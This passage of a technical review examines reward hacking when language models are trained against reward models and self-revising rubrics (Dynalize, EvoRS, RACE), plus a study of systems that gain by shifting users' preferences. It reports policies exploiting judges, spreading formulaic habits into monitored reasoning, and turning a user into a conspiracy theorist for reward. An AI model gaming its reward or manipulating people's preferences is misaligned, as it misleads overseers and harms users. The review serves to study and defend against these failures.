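A shift that is the same for every reward in the group cancels out. If the gaps between rewards change, training can discourage a response it previously reinforced, even though the judge still ranks all four responses in the same order. This happens to C in the third row.

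The case in the last row can happen when training reuses stored responses, or when the judge changes while slow attempts are still running. B gets the strongest reinforcement only because the new version of the judge scored it. Rescoring the whole group with one version removes the error.

Dividing advantages by their spread within the group also hides the fact that a policy-indexed reward is shrinking. If every advantage in a group falls to a fifteenth of its size, the normalised advantages stay the same, but noise makes up more of each update.

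### Why reward curves from different stages can't be compared

Scores from a reward model and its retrained version aren't directly comparable. If the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in one stage, then from 0.3 to 0.6 in the next with a retrained reward model, the second policy could still be better. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, and the size of the differences between them depends on how consistent the training comparisons were. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and recalibrated the scales of the proxy reward models, before comparing their curves.

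Shifting and rescaling can make two reward models' scores comparable only if the adjusted scores would match on the same responses. A stricter reward model that has learned to penalize padding gives lower scores because it measures something different, and shifting and rescaling can't correct for that.

Curves of step advantages are even less informative. Under a policy's own value function, a state's value is the expected return averaged over the actions the policy might take there, so the advantages of those actions average exactly zero in every state. A weak policy and a strong one would therefore both have a flat curve at zero.

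Developers can compare stages by saving a policy from each one and scoring them all with a single judge that was not used in training. Kim and Choi use a related method that scores a policy by its percentile within a fixed pool of recorded behaviour.

Even the true accuracy of training attempts can overstate how much a policy has improved. In Wang's runs with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on test problems rose by 13 percentage points in 50 steps when its answers were randomly sampled, but by only 0.4 points when it always chose the most likely next word. The policy was giving its most likely answers more often, and those answers were hardly more accurate than before.

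### Should developers freeze the judge?

The main arguments for freezing the judge are stability and clear attribution. With a fixed judge, a higher score on the same prompts means the policy's responses have changed. If the judge changes too, developers can't tell from the score whether the policy improved or the judge now scores the same responses higher. Freezing the judge also makes runs repeatable, keeps scores within a group comparable, and keeps any flaw developers find in place long enough to study.

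The argument against freezing the judge is that its mistakes also stay in place while the policy learns to exploit them. By the end, one of Wang's judges accepted every test answer, though only 2% were right. Accuracy on a fixed test set gives little protection, because *EvoRS* (2026) notes that fixed criteria can miss new kinds of response that emerge during training.

The evidence favours freezing the judge within a stage and revising it between stages. Wolf and colleagues' best results came from this arrangement, which keeps the benefits of a fixed judge during each stage. Developers still need an independent check on true quality to decide when to end a stage, because the judge's score may keep rising throughout. They should also save earlier policies, since replacing the judge may come too late to fix the current one.

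### People whose preferences change

In the cases so far, the standard of good behaviour stayed the same, even where the reward measured it badly. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when people's preferences change, possibly because of the AI system. They add the person's state of mind, $\theta$, to the usual description of a task. The same action can then earn different rewards $R_\theta$ depending on $\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$.

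In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a user called Bob. At first Bob hates it, and the first exposure earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure earns +100. Bob's original self would want the system never to show such content, even if he came to like it. His later self would want it always. No policy is best by both standards, so the developers have to choose whose judgement counts:

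- *The preferences Bob has at each moment.* Over three or more steps, the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the later rewards outweigh the first loss. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble this case.
- *The preferences Bob has at the start.* The system now leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the system keeps showing him the content and pulls him back if he begins to change his mind.
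- *The preferences Bob has at the end.* The system has an incentive to influence him even if it acts only once. Ordinary preference training partly resembles this case, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Retraining the reward model may not help. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he'll tell the developers he wants more of the same content, and an accurate new model will reward the system for providing it. Wolf and colleagues' advice to pool all past comparisons is also less convincing here, because their simulated annotator's preferences never changed. Pooling Bob's old and new answers would mix two incompatible sets of preferences.

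Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some incentives and creates others. A system that considers only the next step has no reason to accept Bob's initial displeasure for the sake of later rewards. But it may choose clickbait, which raises engagement now and loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple setting with one irreversible change of preferences, causing the change is always the better choice for the system if its horizon is long enough and the average reward is higher afterwards.

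These examples are constructed, so they show which behaviour an objective rewards, but not how often real training produces it. Which influence is acceptable also can't be determined from the mathematics, because the same numbers could describe an exercise programme that Bob dreads at first and later values.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. It would allow help that Bob would welcome in either state of mind, but in the conspiracy example it allows only doing nothing.

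## What happens when the reward is revised during training?

Retraining a reward model between stages takes time, and the policy can exploit the old one until the stage ends. Several recent systems shorten this cycle by having a language model revise the reward while training continues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, which keeps a Bradley-Terry reward model and subtracts penalties for bad habits that model rewards. The system in *EvoRS* can change the whole scoring procedure. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, which trains the model that writes the rubrics. *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces a simple reward model with stricter ones on a planned schedule.

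| System | What triggers a revision | What proposes it | How the system checks it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalize | Every five steps | GLM 5.2, a language model | The habit must appear in at least two groups of responses, and no existing penalty may cover it | With the next batch of responses |
| EvoRS | Every five steps | GPT-5.4, working as an agent | The old and new versions score the same stored responses | In the following policy updates |
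| RACE | Many groups of responses get high, nearly equal scores | The policy, in a second role as rubric writer | Training rewards rubrics that keep two stored responses in the same order | When policy training resumes |
| FinPercep-RM | A planned stage | The developers | An extra loss keeps the scores of clean images steady | At the next stage |

### Adding penalties to a fixed reward model

Dynalize scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ at training step $t$ as

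$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\sum_{j\in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from a frozen Bradley-Terry model, $B_t$ is the current list of penalties, and $h_j$ is 1 if a judge model finds habit $j$ in the response and 0 otherwise. Baldo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Suppose one counselling reply scores 1.6 and another 1.0, but the first opens with "Okay" and asks two questions at once. If the list includes both habits, the first reply drops to 0.6 and training favours the second.

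Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the 512 responses from the previous step. Its input includes each response's score and whether that score was above its group's average, because training reinforces above-average responses. It can add one penalty at a time, described in a sentence or two. A penalty expires when none of the responses checked at a step trigger it. The search runs in the background, so training doesn't wait for it.

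Group-relative training cancels out any reward change shared by the whole group, so a penalty for a habit has no effect when all 16 responses to a prompt have it. It therefore helps to find new habits early, before every response has them.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. The first was writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The second was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. The researchers measured quality with two outside benchmarks: MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

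| Reward | Counselling, peak | Counselling, step 200 | Writing, peak | Writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the reward model was used alone, its score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The penalties raised the peak and slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

Without penalties, a few habits spread to most responses. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The story prompts came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and the share of reasoning that mentioned it rose from 1% to 59%. This is a problem for developers who read a model's reasoning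 to monitor it.

None of these habits is very harmful on its own. In one held-out conversation, a patient said that irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone recapped the patient's week, offered three exercises and asked two questions. The policy trained with Dynalize asked what had happened in the moment. A recap can be useful, but a counsellor who gives one in every reply is tiresome, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time doesn't account for the repetition.

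Baldo and colleagues therefore also trained on conversations with up to four of the policy's own replies, so that the reward model's input included earlier replies. The benchmark score still rose and then fell with the reward model alone, and stayed high with Dynalize.

### Retraining on the failures that Dynalize found

Dynalize lists the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model might fix them. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They added about 15,000 pairs, built from responses produced during training, to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and scored in the old reward model's top quarter, while the other triggered at least one penalty.

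The new reward model was no more accurate than the old one on the old test set (78.6% against 78.5%), and training against it produced the same rise and fall in the benchmark score. Running Dynalize with the new model uncovered 15 habits, which the paper describes as mostly different from the first set. One was ending conversations with a curt "Night." or "Talk soon.", which could be an overcorrection after so many examples penalised long replies. But several others closely resemble old ones, including stacked questions, repeating the patient's words, and explaining the science behind an exercise. Retraining therefore seems to have left some known failures in place while the policy also developed new ones.

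This result is weaker evidence against retraining in general. The new pairs contained no new human judgements, since their labels came from the penalties and the old reward model's scores. Choosing high-scoring responses as the good examples may also have preserved that model's other mistakes. Wolf and colleagues collected new comparisons from a more reliable judge in each round, and they did see improvement over several rounds.

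### Changing how the reward is calculated

Penalties can correct a reward model, but they don't change the rest of the scoring procedure. *EvoRS* argues that the procedure matters as much as the criteria. It tested three scoring methods on 20 pieces of writing that contained made-up facts or false signs of expertise. A judge that rated overall quality gave them an average of 0.71 out of 1. A checklist gave them 0.96, because they contained everything the prompt had asked for. A method that started from full marks and deducted points for flaws gave them 0.42.

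EvoRS therefore represents the reward as a small graph in which some nodes score a response and others combine the scores. GPT-5.4 reads recent responses and each node's scores, diagnoses a problem, and proposes several changes to the criteria, the scoring methods or the way scores are combined. EvoRS then scores the same stored responses with the current reward and with each revised version. It rejects a revised version that fails to run, makes any of six reliability measures noticeably worse, or produces scores that are too close together. If no revised version is better, EvoRS keeps the current reward.

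In one writing run, the system added criteria tailored to each prompt at step 5 and refined them at step 10. Some responses still scored highly despite leftover placeholders and word-count tags, so at step 15 the system added a node that detects such flaws and multiplied the existing score by the node's output. Because that output is at most 1, the node could lower a reward but never raise it. At step 50, the system rejected a harsher penalty for padding because it made the remaining scores too similar. At step 60, it rejected a rule against mixed scripts because the rule also penalised ordinary technical writing.

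This check shows how a revision would rescore past responses, but not how the policy will adapt to the revised reward, and reward hacking begins with that adaptation.

The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 120 steps on writing and on roleplay. Three language models judged the results, and the table gives their average scores out of 100.

| Reward | Writing | Roleplay |
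|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| One fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| RLER (adds criteria during training) | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| EvoRS, changing criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

EvoRS had a large lead over the fixed rubrics for each prompt in roleplay, where it won 145 of 194 comparisons. Its lead in writing was very small, with 502 wins, 463 losses and 29 ties in 994 comparisons.

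A count of repeated five-word phrases also supports the roleplay result, so it doesn't depend only on the judges' taste. The rate was 12% for EvoRS, 23% for the untrained policy and 31% for the policy trained with fixed rubrics per prompt. The fixed rubrics improved some aspects of roleplay but made the dialogues longer and more circular.

Researchers developed RLER to train models to write research reports. It keeps the scoring method fixed and expands the rubric. After each step, a language model reads the current responses and adds criteria that describe their good or bad features. RLER drops criteria that barely separate the responses and limits how many remain active. In roleplay, its scores varied more within each group of responses than those of the fixed rubrics or EvoRS, yet the policy trained with it did slightly worse than the untrained one, so its criteria apparently separated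 responses by something other than quality. However, this is a limited test of RLER because EvoRS's developers adapted it to these tasks.

### Training the rubric writer

RACE revises the reward only when the scores stop separating responses. One Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters both answers prompts and writes a rubric for each prompt. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge uses the rubric to score the answers.

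Nearly equal scores within a group of answers can mean that the rubric is too crude or that the answers are nearly the same. RACE distinguishes these cases by measuring how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. It excludes both kinds of group from the policy update. If the answers differ, it also stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for training the rubric writer.

Rubric training starts when a running average of the share of groups with high, nearly equal scores passes a threshold, initially 40%. The model writes several new rubrics for each stored pair. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two answers' scores under the old rubric and $m$ is the gap under a new one, the new rubric's reward is

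$$\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. With an old gap of 0.04, a new gap of 0.03 earns 0.6, a gap of 0.05 or more earns 1, and a gap of −0.05 earns −1. Policy training resumes once the average rubric reward stops improving.

This formula rewards a new rubric for keeping the old rubric's ranking, even though the old rubric barely separated the answers. If the old rubric ranked the worse answer higher, training teaches the model to write rubrics that repeat the mistake, and neither human labels nor answer keys correct it.

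Even so, the policy improved on tests that mostly have answer keys. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, RACE averaged 73.0%. EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates between 50 steps of policy training and 50 of rubric training, averaged 71.3%, and training with fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 gave 71.0%. When Chen and colleagues kept RACE's sorting of groups but used fixed 50-step phases, the average was 71.3%, so the timing of the switches seems to matter.

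With RACE, all eight answers still received the same score in 24.5% of groups, and this share didn't trend upward during training. In almost all of these groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. In a run with fixed phases, the share of tied groups rose from 27% at step 600 to 44% at step 1,000.

### Starting with a simpler reward

FinPercep-RM changes its reward during training to make learning easier at first and reward hacking harder later. The policy restores detail to low-resolution images. A standard image-quality model gives each image a single score, which the policy can raise while leaving ugly local artefacts. The full FinPercep-RM also maps where the defects are, but training the policy with it from the start was unstable. Liu and colleagues therefore begin with the standard model and add the defect map in stages.

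The ranking loss trains the reward model to score a clean image above a partly damaged one, and a partly damaged one above a fully processed one. The zero point can still drift between stages, so another loss keeps each clean image's score close to its score under the original model. Even with this loss, the gaps between the scores of good and bad images can change.

### Do rewards have to change?

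*EvoRS* concludes that even a comprehensive fixed reward can't stay reliable in open-ended tasks. The best evidence is the run that used EvoRS's final reward from the beginning. It scored 60.6 in roleplay, slightly below the untrained policy, while the run that reached the same reward through a series of revisions scored 65.7. The sequence of rewards therefore seems to matter as well as the final one.

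But this comparison doesn't test whether the revisions have to respond to the policy. A reward that suits a policy late in training may be a poor one to start training with, as in FinPercep-RM. One could replay the same sequence of rewards while training a fresh policy. If the new policy did as well as the original, a planned schedule would be enough.

On writing tasks, the policy trained with the fixed final reward also hacked less than the one trained with full EvoRS, by the paper's own measure: hidden auditors found signs of reward hacking in 5.4% of its responses, compared with 6.5% for EvoRS. The fixed-reward policy's quality score was only 0.7 points lower.

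Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize's evolving penalties with no penalties, but not with a fixed list applied from the start, so their experiment shows that penalties help but not that updating them does. Stopping the run without penalties at its peak would have closed about three-quarters of the final gap between the two methods in counselling, and almost as much in writing. Dynalize's peak was still higher in both tasks, so the method did more than prevent overtraining.

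The comparisons in the RACE paper show that changing a rubric during training isn't enough by itself to improve results. RLCER, which trains the policy and the rubric writer jointly, averaged 68.6%, below the 70.1% for fixed rubrics written by the untrained Qwen3-8B. RACE's lead depends on its settings. With shorter target phases, or when it set aside fewer groups, its average fell to 71.4%, almost the same as EvoLM's.

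**Who judged the results?** In the Dynalize experiments, GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patient and judged the conversations. Dynalize's gain could therefore have come from removing habits that GLM 5.2 happens to score harshly. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judge the same counselling conversations. Late in training, Dynalize led by 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as the judge and by 0.46 and 0.64 with the other two, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the gain. Baldo and colleagues did not repeat this check for creative writing.

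EvoRS used GPT-5.4 to revise the reward and GPT-5.6-Terra as one of three judges. EvoRS ranked first with all three, and the related judge didn't score it unusually high. In writing, that judge scored EvoRS only 0.2 points above the untrained policy, while the other two scored it about 3 points above. RACE has the most independent evaluation, because most of its benchmarks have fixed answers.

All three papers compare methods using the same number of policy updates, but not the same amount of computing. On writing tasks, EvoRS steps averaged 802 seconds, compared with 511 for a fixed task rubric and 664 for fixed rubrics per prompt. Dynalize adds a judge call for every response and a periodic search for habits. RACE needed about 200 rubric updates, compared with 500 for EvoLM, but its scores come from three new runs, while those for the other methods come from earlier reports.

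The counselling comparison consists of one run per method, and EvoRS's confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The evidence is good enough to recommend revising a reward that the policy is visibly exploiting, but it doesn't establish that every reward must be revised during training. A developer should first try early stopping and a fixed list of known bad behaviours.

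### Could the policy and the reward drift together?

If the reward and the policy each adapt to the other, both could move away from what people want while the scores remain high. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, which it calls a co-evolution trap, in agents that build up a library of written skills during training.

These agents revise their skill library and keep a revision if it helps the current policy. If, by the end of training, the system has considered every rewording of the library and kept the best one, then no rewording can help the final policy, and most will probably hurt it. Feng and colleagues prove this, though real systems satisfy the assumption only roughly. In their tests, no rewording improved a final policy by more than the noise. In five of six settings, policies became more sensitive to at least one kind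 of edit as training went on.

One agent completed 76.9% of simulated household tasks with its own skill library, 64.3% after another model reworded the skills without changing their meaning, and 63.3% with no skills. Across the six settings, the most damaging kind of edit removed 52–93% of the benefit of having skills.

This is only an analogy for rewards. An agent reads its skills when it is in use, whereas a reward plays no part after training, so rewording a rubric later can't make the policy worse. The systems are similar in how they accept revisions. EvoRS keeps changes that work well on the current policy's responses, and a reward chosen this way may end up fitting only that policy. EvoRS's final reward did poorly when used on a fresh policy, as one would expect if this had happened, although a fixed reward might also have failed for other reasons.

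RACE is the most exposed to joint drift because the same parameters generate both the answers and the rubrics, so an update that improves one can change the other. The frozen judge provides some stability, but it applies whatever rubric it receives. If the model's rubrics gradually came to favour patterns in its own answers, the judge would score those patterns highly.

Feng and colleagues' audit could be adapted to test for this. They require an outside tool to make the edits, so that a method's developers can't choose easy ones. For a reward, outsiders could reword the final rubric without changing its meaning, or replace the judge with one from another model family, and then score the final policy again. A large fall in the score would suggest that the policy had learned the rubric's wording or the judge's quirks.

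Another safeguard is to keep one measure of success fixed. *COEVO* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) revises a policy's instructions every five steps but never changes the reward for solving a task. It rejects new instructions if performance on that reward falls too far. This works for mathematics and code, where software can check the answer. In counselling or creative writing, the fixed measure would have to come from people or from another imperfect judge.

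### Auditing a reward that rewrites itself

An auditor can test a fixed reward once, because it scores every response by the same standard, but has to test every version of a reward that revises itself during training. A version that looks harmless may also have trained the policy into a habit that a later version hides.

How hard the revisions are to audit depends on their form. Dynalize added 20 penalties in the counselling run, each a short paragraph in plain English. An auditor can read the whole list in a few minutes, which is impossible with the parameters of a retrained Bradley-Terry model. EvoRS records each accepted and rejected change, but the auditor also has to work out how the nodes interact. RACE is the hardest to audit because it writes a new rubric for every prompt, or 32,000 rubrics over 500 policy updates with 64 prompts each.

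The list of penalties also covers only failures that the proposing model detected. Dynalize's instructions to GLM 5.2 gave excessive length, stacked questions, and formulaic openings, closings and structure as typical examples, and most of the 20 counselling penalties address problems like these. None concerns a dangerous mistake, such as missing a sign that a patient might be suicidal. The policy may never have made such a mistake, or GLM 5.2 may not have detected it. If the proposing model misses the same flaw as the reward model, it won't suggest a penalty for it. The invented platform rules that misled both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments could go uncorrected for this reason.

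Dynalize is also likely to miss rare failures, even ones the proposing model would recognise. It samples two responses from each of 16 groups and requires evidence from two groups. If 2% of responses have a certain flaw, spread evenly across prompts, the sample will contain enough evidence in about 13% of checks, so Dynalize will probably find the flaw within 50 steps. If 0.2% have it, the chance of finding it at least once in the 40 checks of a 200-step run is only about 7%. Missing it may be acceptable if the flaw is an overused word, but not if it is dangerous advice.

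Developers could log every version of the reward, along with the responses that prompted each change and the scores before and after it. They could then score one fixed set of responses with every version. Any change in those scores must come from the reward, because the responses stay the same.

The second is a held-out check that the revising model can't see. *EvoRS* includes such a check. Its developers defined the signs of reward hacking before comparing the methods, hid them from GPT-5.4, and had another model look for them. On 60 responses, people and two models all gave the same label 85% of the time. The check has to stay out of the revision process, because if the system starts choosing revisions that improve the check's results, it becomes another target to exploit.

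The third is human approval, which would take little work for Dynalize because it adds at most one penalty every five steps. It would also be feasible for EvoRS, whose paper lists ten accepted revisions in the first 70 steps of writing training. A counsellor might object, for example, to the penalty for reassuring patients that an exercise needn't be done perfectly. For RACE, people could approve changes to the training method or inspect a sample of rubrics, but couldn't read them all.

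Reviewers who approve penalties can reject bad ones, but they also need to read unflagged responses to find problems for which nobody has proposed a penalty. They may disagree about what counts as bad. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating a language model's responses with a shared rubric.

The papers on Dynalize, EvoRS and RACE don't measure how much human approval would improve the results, or whether logs help people find a harmful revision. The closest measurement is EvoRS's test of an automatic safeguard, the option to reject all proposed changes and keep the current reward. Without this option, quality fell by 1.8 points in roleplay and 0.2 in writing. Reward hacking rose from 5.3% to 8.0% per turn in roleplay but fell from 6.5% to 5.4% in writing.
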